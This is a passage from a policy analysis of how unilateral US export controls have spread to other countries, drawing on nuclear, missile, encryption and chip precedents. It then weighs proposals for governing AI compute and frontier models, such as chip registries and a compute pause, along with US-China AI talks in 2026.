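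| Nuclear supply | March 1978 | Canada, 1976; all main suppliers, 1992 | 14 years to the common rule | 27 states in 1992 | Germany until 1990, France until 1991 | Until it led the 2008 exemption for India | Durable, with one large exemption |
| Encryption | October 1996 (key recovery) | December 1998 (64-bit limit only) | 2 years | 33 Wassenaar members | Germany, Canada and others, on key recovery | No | Limit dropped in 2000 |
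| Armed drones | February 2015 | Declaration only, October 2016 | No adoption in law | Over 50 signatories | China, Israel, Turkey, France | Loosened it from 2018 | No agreed standards |
| Chipmaking equipment | October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 | 9 months | Japan, Netherlands | South Korea, so far | Yes, and tightened it | In force, disputed |
| AI chips | October 2022 | Malaysia, July 2025 | 2 years 9 months | Malaysia, for American chips only | Singapore enforces only multilateral controls | Changed it several times | Much compliance, little adoption |
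| Frontier models | June 2026 | None | None | Nobody | Nobody had to choose | Dropped it after 18 days | Nothing to adopt |

Some of these dates involve a choice. Canada required full-scope safeguards two years before the United States did, so the nuclear lag is 14 years only if it is counted until all the main suppliers had agreed. The table leaves out intrusion software because European governments led and the United States followed almost eight years later.

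*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the chip controls as largely unilateral at first, with American allies joining later. This is true of the controls on machines that make chips. For the chips themselves, the clearest example of another country adopting controls is Malaysia's permit rule. The United States has needed foreign laws less here because its own rule already covers chips made in Taiwan.

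### Coercion

The Dutch controls on lithography machines are the clearest modern case of coercion. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) quotes a former Biden administration official who said the Netherlands agreed to limit exports only "under significant duress", with American extraterritorial controls as "hammers in the background". The case meets Simmons and colleagues' criteria for coercion because the coercer, the policy it wanted and the channel of pressure are all identifiable.

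The other test, whether the most dependent states move first, gives a less clear result. South Korean chipmakers need American tools and software as much as anyone does, yet by 2025 South Korea had passed no matching law. Its companies cut their sales of advanced chips to China to comply with American rules, and the United States gave Samsung and SK Hynix waivers for their Chinese plants. Once foreign companies comply, the leading state has less reason to press their government for a matching law.

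In 1996, Congress threatened penalties against foreign companies that invested in Iran's energy industry. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) reports that the European Union and Japan protested, but that the law helped deny Iran any appreciable foreign capital.

Coercion can also fail outright. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the embargo and fulfil their contracts (Lind and Mastanduno). Euratom had similarly held out when the United States cut off nuclear exports in 1978.

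Coercion is a plausible but unproven explanation for Japan's 2023 rule. American officials threatened Tokyo Electron as well as ASML, but Japan also has a territorial dispute with China and has been building up its own military. The timing of Malaysia's permit rule suggests pressure, but there is no documented threat to confirm it.

### Competition

Rival sellers weakened or delayed several of the rules. There is plenty of evidence for this because governments and companies talk openly about lost orders. Jordan bought Chinese drones after the United States refused to sell it American ones. In the 1970s, West Germany and France sold nuclear technology on terms that the United States disliked.

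Competition helped a rule spread when governments already expected some restriction and wanted their rivals to face the same one. This is why the founders of the missile regime wanted a common list, and it is one reason France accepted the nuclear guidelines of 1978. In both cases the governments negotiated the text together before any of them could gain from a head start.

For export rules to spread the way California's car emission rules did, foreign companies bound by American law would have to lobby their own governments for matching rules. Nothing similar has happened with chipmaking equipment, where ASML's managers have argued against tighter limits. A carmaker can still sell cars under an emission rule, but an export ban removes a customer, so the company it binds has less to gain from lobbying for a matching rule.

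### Learning and emulation

Governments tightened their export controls because discoveries in Iraq and Libya showed them that their own controls had failed, not because they were copying a policy they had seen succeed abroad.

China's export control law is the best evidence of one state learning from another's controls. China modelled the law on the American system but rejected that system's purpose.

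The lack of learning may be partly due to the mixed results of past controls. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the controls used during and after the Cold War. It found that efforts to deny technology slowed determined buyers but rarely stopped them, and spurred some to develop their own. Both a sceptical trade ministry and a worried defence ministry could cite that record to support their positions.

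Emulation begins once a list exists. Israel, Estonia and Latvia have followed the lists or guidelines of regimes they had not joined, and dozens of governments that sold no armed drones joined the drone declaration. Joining in this way requires little of a government, so emulation spreads the text of rules much better than it spreads refusals to export. Emulation may also have played a part in France's reversal on nuclear exports in 1991, though the end of the Cold War gave France another reason.

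### Bargaining

Martin observes in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* that when one state leads a sanctions effort, the others are tempted to let it bear the costs. The leader gets them to join by linking the sanctions to some other issue, through threats or side payments.

The missile regime has the best record of side payments, especially to Russia and Brazil. The Emirati company G42 made a comparable trade three decades later, when it gave up Chinese equipment in exchange for American technology.

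Several of the regime's bargains, including those with Russia and China, held up badly. Rewards are hard to take back once a government has received them. Bargaining can also weaken a rule, as it did when the United States used its influence to secure the nuclear exemption for India.

Threats and rewards together explain why many of the early followers adopted American rules. They are a much weaker explanation for the spread of the nuclear condition, one of the most durable rules in the table, because Germany and France accepted it more than a decade after American pressure had peaked.

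### When followers build substitutes

American leverage comes largely from the position of American companies in world supply chains. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that some networks concentrate power at a few central points, and that states with authority over those points can use them to gather information or cut off adversaries. Chips fit the theory well because almost every chipmaker uses some American equipment or design software.

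Lind and Mastanduno accept that such controls can work at first, but expect them to weaken as the targets adapt and coalition members tire of them. They compare these controls with CoCom's, which operated under better conditions. CoCom's members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union. Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10% of their total trade, while China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's decisions also applied to all members at once, whereas in 2022 Chinese buyers could stockpile equipment while Washington negotiated with each ally separately.

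CoCom still failed to stop some prohibited sales. In 1987 American analysts found unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines and traced them to milling machinery that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold to the Soviet Union.

Buyers in friendly countries also adapt to export rules. American satellite makers' share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the drop to export rules that encouraged foreign companies to design out American parts. Other changes in the satellite market may have contributed. CSET's *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* also treats the space industry as a warning about unintended consequences. Woodward and Rogoyski go further and argue that the "mere possibility of denial" was enough to make both allies and rivals build alternatives.

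Ordinary licensing delays have the same effect. In a March 2026 CSIS survey, 54% of semiconductor and information technology companies said they had lost business because of slow American licensing. Some of those licences were presumably for buyers the US government did not want to refuse.

Buyers cannot always switch suppliers. A satellite maker could find another source of components, but ASML cannot easily replace its American light sources. Followers therefore tend to comply when finding a substitute would take many years, and to look for one when it would take two or three. If a leader uses its leverage often, followers have a reason to start looking early.

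Formal institutions might hold followers together for longer. Drezner studied 110 sanctions episodes between 1914 and 1990. In 61 of them the leading state got no cooperation from others, and in only ten did it get significant cooperation. He then estimated how cooperation, on a four-point scale, affected the size of the target's concessions. Without the support of an international organisation, each step up the scale lowered his index of concessions by 0.59. With that support, the effect of each step was

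−0.59 + 0.92 = +0.33

so cooperation helped. Drezner's explanation is that informal coalitions backslide. Governments agree to join and then face pressure at home to resume trade, so the target waits them out. International organisations reassure members that the others are holding firm, and offer them benefits for staying.

Only 24 of the episodes had such support, so the second result is less secure than the first. Sanctions also have a different aim from export controls. A coalition that collapses after three years has probably failed to change a government's policy, but it may still have kept a machine out of a weapons plant during that time.

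Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, two export control specialists, have called for a successor to CoCom aimed at China, Russia and other authoritarian states. Lind and Mastanduno oppose the idea because they think a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides in public, and that some would refuse. Both arguments could be right, since a formal body might have fewer but more committed members. Existing bodies are also slow. According to CSIS, a new or revised Wassenaar control takes three years on average.

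### Five conditions, tested against the cases

A rule is easier to spread when there are few sellers to persuade. Drezner cites trade theory for a rough threshold. If sellers' goods are interchangeable, only a state with more than half of world production capacity can change the terms on which the target buys. The United States and its allies easily exceed that threshold for lithography machines, but fell below it for armed drones once China began selling them.

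The nuclear condition fits worst. Only seven suppliers met in London in 1975, yet French opposition blocked the condition until the 1990s. Agreement is simpler among few suppliers, but each refusal does more damage.

Gallagher and colleagues conclude that governments may be able to control hardware if some part of its supply chain has few suppliers, but will probably fail to deny access to a technology that is almost entirely software. Reactors and bus-sized lithography machines, which officials can see and count, support the first conclusion, and the spread of free encryption programs supports the second.

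Intrusion software is code, which is hard to observe, yet even the United States eventually adopted the control on it. European companies kept selling surveillance tools despite the control. Visibility therefore seems to affect whether a control works more than whether governments adopt it.

Rules can spread when other countries feel the same threat. Ford expects the regimes on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to survive great-power rivalry because the rivals share an interest in them. Gallagher and colleagues found that joint American and Soviet arrangements against nuclear proliferation were weaker than some people wanted but more stable than the controls on conventional technology.

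The Dutch rule on chipmaking equipment is the hardest to explain by a shared threat, because the Netherlands acted within eleven months although it faces no direct military threat from China. But the rule is only three years old, and the Dutch government is already resisting the next American demand. The pipeline dispute shows that countries that share a threat can still disagree.

**Compensation for lost sales.** Russia and Brazil received something in return for accepting missile controls. The nuclear suppliers fit this mechanism worst, because they received nothing and the condition became acceptable when the market for reactors shrank. The important factor seems to be how much a supplier loses by refusing a sale, which either a payment or a weak market can reduce. ASML had a temporary cushion because its sales to China kept growing.

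A unilateral export rule is more likely to spread if the state that made it also obeys it. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Martin (1992) concluded that sanctions are credible largely when the leading state is willing to bear heavy costs and an international institution is involved. The United States kept to its condition on nuclear exports, which became a lasting norm. It soon dropped or loosened its limits on encryption, drones and AI models, and none of these became a lasting norm.

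Missile technology fits worst. The United States has loosened its own rule several times, most visibly for large drones since 2020, but the other members have not rewritten the guidelines to match. By then the rule was part of their own law and licensing practice. CoCom also survived repeated changes in American policy. Ford describes how its restrictions on China eased in steps from 1972, as Washington came to see Beijing as a counterweight to Moscow. The allies generally wanted more trade, so the United States had little trouble keeping them in CoCom when it relaxed its rule.

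Of the five mechanisms, a shared threat comes closest to separating the lasting rules from the rest. CoCom lasted 45 years, the missile regime has lasted 39 and the common nuclear condition 34. CoCom opposed an armed bloc on the borders of several members, and the other two concern nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them. No American rule in the table that lacked a comparable shared threat has yet lasted ten years in other countries' law. The rule on chipmaking equipment is the most likely to do so.

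### Limits of the evidence

Eight cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. Five conditions that are either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations appear in none of the cases. Several conditions also tend to occur together. Nuclear technology, for example, has few suppliers, involves large equipment and frightens almost everyone. No statistical method could separate the effects of these conditions with so few cases.

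The cases are also famous, which probably makes adoption look more common than it is. American controls that no other country copied and that officials quietly dropped are less likely to appear in memoirs, and they produce no international regime. In Drezner's broader sample of sanctions, 55% of the episodes drew no cooperation, although sanctions are a different policy and his data end in 1990.

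The dates record when governments adopted a rule, not necessarily when they began to apply it. Pryor's *Beyond Economics and Security* questions the assumption that even like-minded countries implement shared controls in the same way. The newest cases have also had little time to fail, and early results can change. In 1981 the nuclear condition would have looked like a defeat for the United States, and in early 1999 the encryption limit would have looked like a success.

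No one can observe what allies would have done without the American rule. Canada's 1976 decision shows that at least one supplier adopted the nuclear condition before Congress did, and after Iraq others might have done the same without American pressure. The Dutch government gave its own reasons for restricting more machines in 2023. The official who spoke of duress had served in the administration that applied the pressure, and so had some reason to think the pressure was decisive.

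## How far the precedents fit AI compute and frontier models

AI hardware meets most of the conditions for a lasting export rule, but it lacks the one that has mattered most in the past, a threat that both sellers and buyers recognise. AI models come closer to meeting that condition but meet almost none of the others.

### Computing power

The AI chip supply chain is unusually concentrated. Haydn Belfield notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea agree on a rule, nobody else can yet undermine it by supplying comparable chips in large numbers.

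Rented computing power is different, because any company that buys enough chips can rent them out. Nscale, for example, rented Nvidia chips in Norway to a ByteDance subsidiary without having to manufacture anything. A rule on renting therefore needs help from every country with large data centres, which is a much longer list.

Officials can easily find a lithography machine the size of a bus, and they can find a large data centre by its electricity use. Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. In this respect they are more like the inverters that Britain tried to keep from Pakistan in the 1970s than like reactors. Officials also cannot tell from outside a data centre what its chips are computing.

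The cost of refusing a sale is rising. The nuclear suppliers accepted full-scope safeguards after reactor orders had dried up, whereas chip sales are growing fast. A chipmaker with a full order book can still afford to turn a customer away, but a Thai cloud company barred from renting to large Chinese customers has lost part of its market, and its government has received nothing in return.

Current American chip controls are aimed at China, and most countries that host data centres do not regard China as an enemy. Belfield expects governments to find a broader reason for controls once they worry about dangerous AI itself, because a government that regulates its own developers strictly would not want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that doesn't. This is plausible, but so far governments have justified chip controls mostly by who the buyer is and where the chips might end up, and very little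 by how the buyer's country regulates AI.

### Models

The most capable closed models also come from only a few companies. But some of their rivals give away models that are only months behind, so a buyer refused by an American developer can get an equivalent model by waiting.

Model weights are also easy to move. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Customs officers have no realistic way to find it.

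Selling access over the internet avoids this problem because the developer keeps the weights. The United States tried something similar in 1972, when it stopped exporting satellite launchers and offered to launch other countries' satellites instead. But a customer who bought a launch learned little about building rockets, while a model's customers can copy some of its abilities through distillation.

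Governments agree more about the danger from models than about the danger from chips. American, British and Chinese officials have all said they fear AI systems that help attackers break into critical networks. But the encryption precedent suggests this shared fear may not lead to shared limits. Governments hesitated to limit encryption because their own banks and ministries needed it, and defenders need the same hacking models to find flaws in their own software.

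Chinese developers would also lose many of their foreign users under a ban on publishing weights. The United States has not kept to a rule of its own either, since it has withdrawn both the June order and its control on model weights.

| Object | Closest precedent | Where the likeness breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Reactors and reprocessing plants | No treaty commits buyers to do without them |
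| AI chips | Dual-use nuclear parts such as inverters | Far fewer makers, and each generation is soon outdated |
| Rented computing power | Supplies of nuclear fuel | Inspectors can measure fuel, but operators see little of what a customer computes |
| Closed model weights | Rocket production technology | A rocket design still needs a factory, while weights need only chips |
| Access over the internet | The American launch offer of 1972 | Customers can learn from the answers |
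| Open-weight copies | Free encryption programs | Very few developers can afford to make a frontier model |
| Training on a model's outputs | Copying a plant that a foreign supplier built | The copier needs no help from the supplier's engineers |

### Access rules and conduct rules

Export controls govern who receives a technology, while most AI safety proposals concern how developers build, test and release it. Belfield lists four duties that governments had begun to place on developers by 2024: to notify the government before a very large training run, to describe how they protect the model from theft, to report large data centres, and to share the results of safety tests. All four apply to domestic companies whether or not they export anything.

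A supplier can still make access depend on the buyer's conduct, as full-scope safeguards did for countries that wanted to import reactors. Chip licences already require security standards, limits on resale and checks on customers. They could also require testing of the models trained on the chips. For example, if a company in the Gulf wanted 35,000 chips to train its own model, BIS could license half of them now and the rest after a government institute had tested the finished model for hacking ability.

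Suppliers can attach only conditions that somebody can check. Inspectors can count chips, read visitor logs and test a site's defences against intruders. They would find it much harder to tell whether a developer had tested a model thoroughly or had hidden a more capable version.

The larger limit is that export conditions cannot reach the exporting country's own developers. An American company that trains a model in Texas and sells it only to Americans exports nothing. Anthropic made promises about testing and reporting around the time the June order on it ended, but the government's leverage depended on the company's foreign sales. The government would have had no such leverage over a developer that used a powerful model only inside its own offices, with American staff.

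Export conditions also cannot bind a rival that doesn't buy the exported product. Washington's conditions on H200 sales to China had little effect once Beijing had told companies to avoid the chip. The US has no licence to withdraw from a Chinese developer that uses Huawei chips or Nvidia chips it already owns.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on whom the rules would bind. Nuclear suppliers required full-scope safeguards of buyers that might become dangerous, and exempted the nuclear-weapon states. The most capable AI models come from the United States, which sells the best chips, and from China, which is trying to end its dependence on them. An access rule modelled on the nuclear one would put its strictest duties on countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, where few people expect anyone to build a frontier model soon.

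### Chips for Peace

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced AI technology within a small club of American allies. Some researchers propose a similar club that would also give its members duties and reward outsiders for good behaviour.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its title from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's December 1953 speech proposing to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy while limiting its dangers. Under O'Keefe's proposal, member countries would commit to regulating frontier AI development at home, sharing the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stopping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, chiefly by controlling exports of AI hardware.

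O'Keefe's scheme would bind the leading state as well as its customers. Members would accept some limits on their own developers and give up some of the profits in return for protection against competitors with lower standards. They would rely on their national regulators to catch an unsafe training run, so each government would vouch for companies it also wants to succeed. O'Keefe addresses the United States and its democratic allies, so China would at first be outside the scheme and would probably see it as little more than the present controls.

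The original Atoms for Peace also shows a risk in sharing technology. India's 1974 nuclear device relied on a Canadian reactor from that generous period. Chips are somewhat safer to share because a reactor runs for decades, while a chip becomes uncompetitive within a few years. A supplier that regrets sharing its chips can therefore withhold the next generation.

### A Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield models his Secure Chips Agreement on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids members to export nuclear material to states without safeguards. Under the agreement, an International AI Agency would set standards for frontier developers and check that governments enforced them. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant, but a country that came into compliance could buy them again.

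Each member would have to regulate its developers and track its chips. In return, it would get continued access to new chips and some assurance that nobody else was secretly training a dangerous model. Belfield would limit the agreement to the most advanced chips, which he and his co-authors estimated at about one in every 400,000 chips made.

The tracking would begin with a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough at first: Nvidia, TSMC (the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would have a unique number, and if it went missing, the last registered holder would be responsible. Auditors would visit a random sample of sites and would not need to check every chip. Anyone training a frontier model illegally would need thousands of chips, so even a modest sample would probably reveal that some were missing.

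Later chips could also help to prove where they are. A trusted computer near the declared site sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most

300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 km away

A chip moved 8,000 km away would take at least 53 milliseconds to reply. Smugglers can delay a reply but not speed it up, so they could make a distant chip seem close only by extracting the secret key it uses to sign its replies.

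Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be relatively small. The later CNAS estimate for that year was much higher. This strengthens the case for a registry but weakens the assumption that existing controls are a sound base for one.

He admits that countries might resent the agreement as they resented the nuclear treaty, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might object. Both have since obtained chips through separate deals with Washington, so they have less reason to accept international inspectors. Inspections would also take time to arrange. The IAEA agreed on its model for full inspections more than a decade after its founding. In the 1990s, American drug companies helped defeat inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets.

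Belfield expects the agency to start without China because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fear of espionage. His agreement would at least let China regain access to American chips. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered very few H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Beijing seems less interested in regaining that access than Belfield assumed, at least when the chips are second-best.

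### A regime that could support a pause

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, proposing a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop training runs above an agreed size worldwide. One author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt.

The design has three parts. Chips would carry built-in limits, such as a cap on the number of operations or a licence code that an authority must renew to keep the chip working. A global registry would track chips from factory to user, and sellers would check who their customers are. Governments would set production quotas and export controls, then audit supply chains and computing records to catch violations.

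The authors give figures that regulators often use: 10^25 operations as the ceiling for one training run, and 10^20 operations a second for a large cluster. About 100,000 H100s would reach that speed at their peak. They would also reach the training ceiling in

10^25 ÷ 10^20 = 100,000 seconds

which is about 28 hours. Limiting the size of clusters to that figure would therefore do little to enforce the ceiling. Somebody would have to measure how much computation each training run used, which is why the authors want meters and limits in the chips themselves. The limits would cover only new chips unless owners of existing ones agreed to modify them.

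Under a pause, members would give up the right to train the largest models in exchange for confidence that their rivals had stopped too. The agreement could not work without China, and it would bind the United States at least as tightly as anyone else. Export controls are a minor part of it, since they could keep chips from countries that refused to join but could not make the two leading AI powers stop. A pause would be more like an arms control treaty between rivals than any of the export rules that began in Washington. According to the proposal, the political will does not exist yet and some of the hardware is not ready.

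### Putting models on the existing lists

SIPRI has examined the more modest option of applying the existing export control regimes to AI models. Under their rules, software is controlled if it is named on a control list or was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item. Technical information is controlled only if it is needed for a controlled item to reach the performance described on the list.

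A model trained on labelled radar images to guide a controlled missile would probably fall under existing export control lists. A basic learning algorithm usually would not, because it has thousands of other uses. A general-purpose chatbot rarely would either, even if it could explain much about rocket engines. The regimes also usually exempt anything in the public domain, including open-weight models. The lists are therefore better suited to narrow military systems than to frontier models.

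Catch-all controls cover any model that a seller knows is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons project. The transfer usually leaves no trace at a border, and SIPRI notes that enforcement may need special audits and digital forensics.

SIPRI recommends that governments publish how they interpret these tests, specify which uses should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons, and consider adding sensitive technologies such as facial recognition to control lists. Governments would take on more licensing work, and exporters would get clearer and more uniform rules. China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Russia can block changes to its lists, so new entries are more likely to appear first in European or national law.

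SIPRI also finds that governments have never agreed on which military uses of AI are unacceptable enough to justify refusing a sale. The nuclear suppliers wrote their control list after the Non-Proliferation Treaty was in place, but governments are trying to write one for AI models before they have a comparable agreement.

| Proposal | Members give | Members get | How cheating comes to light | China |
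|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Domestic regulation, shared benefits | Protection from being undercut | National regulators, export enforcement | Outside at first |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Domestic regulation, chip tracking | Advanced chips | Registry, random audits, location checks | Probably outside, with a way in |
| Compute Pause Button | The right to train the largest models | Assurance that rivals stop too | Limits in chips, registry, audits | Essential from the start |
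| Existing regimes | More licensing of models | Clearer common rules | Company audits, digital forensics | Outside Wassenaar |

### Is the advantage in chips running out?

Three of these four proposals depend on chips staying scarce and necessary. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Chatham House, 2026) casts doubt on both assumptions. Smuggling is widespread, and developers get more from each chip by improving their algorithms and running models more efficiently, as DeepSeek did to build competitive models. Smaller, cheaper models may also matter more to an economy than the best one.

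A calculation shows how better methods could erode a fixed limit. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre can supply Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H100s before its supplier needs a licence. Running all year at peak speed, they would perform

760 × 989 trillion × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 operations

or about a quarter of the 10^26 at which BIS once controlled model weights. Suppose, purely for illustration, that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After about 16 months, a developer could use those 760 chips for a year and match a model that had originally taken 10^26 operations. BIS would have to keep lowering its limit to hold the same ability out of reach.

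If a certain level of hacking ability is dangerous, it stays dangerous after the leading developers have moved past it. The usual reply, that developers with more chips stay ahead because everyone's methods improve, is correct but doesn't address this danger. Belfield accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if computing power stopped driving progress.

CFR's supply figures give defenders of the controls a better reply, since they show Huawei falling further behind Nvidia each year to 2027. Chips also determine how many copies of a model a company can run, which matters more as companies use large teams of AI agents. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. The advantage is probably shrinking faster in training a dangerous model than in using one on a large scale.

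### Can chips buy agreement on safety?

A Chatham House paper makes a different objection, that chips are a poor bargaining tool. It argues that the Biden and Trump administrations both treated them as a prize to withhold or trade, and that American policy changed so often that allies could not plan around it.

Washington has used access to chips to win concessions, including Chinese rare-earth licences in 2025, but China made no promise about AI safety in that deal. Black-market prices suggest that Chinese companies still want the newest chips, but Bessent said in November that China could buy nothing more advanced than the H200. Selling China the chips that might win a serious concession would give up the lead that the controls are meant to protect.

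Smaller countries are a better target for bargains that trade chip access for safeguards, because they want the chips and cannot make them. CNAS (2025) advised Washington to keep working with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards, on secure data centres. Such bargains can spread security standards among buyers, but they leave out the United States and China, where most frontier models come from.

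### Do cut-offs drive partners away?

Chatham House warns American allies against relying for their security on AI systems they do not control, and sees the growth of sovereign AI projects as a response to American unpredictability. Something similar happened in the space industry in the 1970s, when the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. The dispute helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which later took much of the commercial launch market.

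European governments needed several years and a lot of money to build the Ariane rocket, and a country that wants to replace Nvidia would need more of both. Most sovereign AI projects will run on American-designed chips, so they reduce a country's dependence on American models much more than its dependence on American hardware. Chinese open-weight models let countries replace American models cheaply. Cutting off access to American models is therefore likely to backfire sooner than restricting chips.

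CNAS suggested reducing demand for sovereign computing power by helping countries get useful AI applications. That advice made sense in July 2025, but after the June 2026 order, a government considering relying on such applications would have to ask whether they might suddenly stop working.

Chatham House would rather have governments control AI in several layers, with limits on training, rules on who can send a model what kind of request, and identity checks on cloud customers, so that an adversary would have to get round all of them at once. But the layers work only if governments run them together, and Washington and Beijing dominate the infrastructure. An American ally might accept this arrangement if it had a say in when to refuse a customer, as CoCom's members did, but the June order gave allies no such say.

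### What Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026

The United States and China have been holding talks on AI, but the results have mostly not covered export controls. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a government dialogue on AI (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mainly in the developing world, and that Chinese commentators saw this as the reason Washington wanted to talk.

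U.S. and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Days later, at their Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

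On November 10 Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be the most useful subject for anyone seeking common norms, because it could extend to China the kind of shared measurement that American and British testers applied to Kimi K3.

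Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and that competition over AI would not affect this. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military operations. Only the American account therefore includes the year's most concrete commitment, and neither account explains how anyone would check it.

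It is nevertheless a rule about conduct that would bind both leading powers. No export control produced it. The reported reason for it is a danger to both countries, and neither has to give up a sale. On the same day, Trump also spoke against global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition makes a broader agreement on how companies build and release models unlikely for now.

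Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips and export controls remained in dispute at Shenzhen. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China counts the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they still have to settle the future of their tariff truce.
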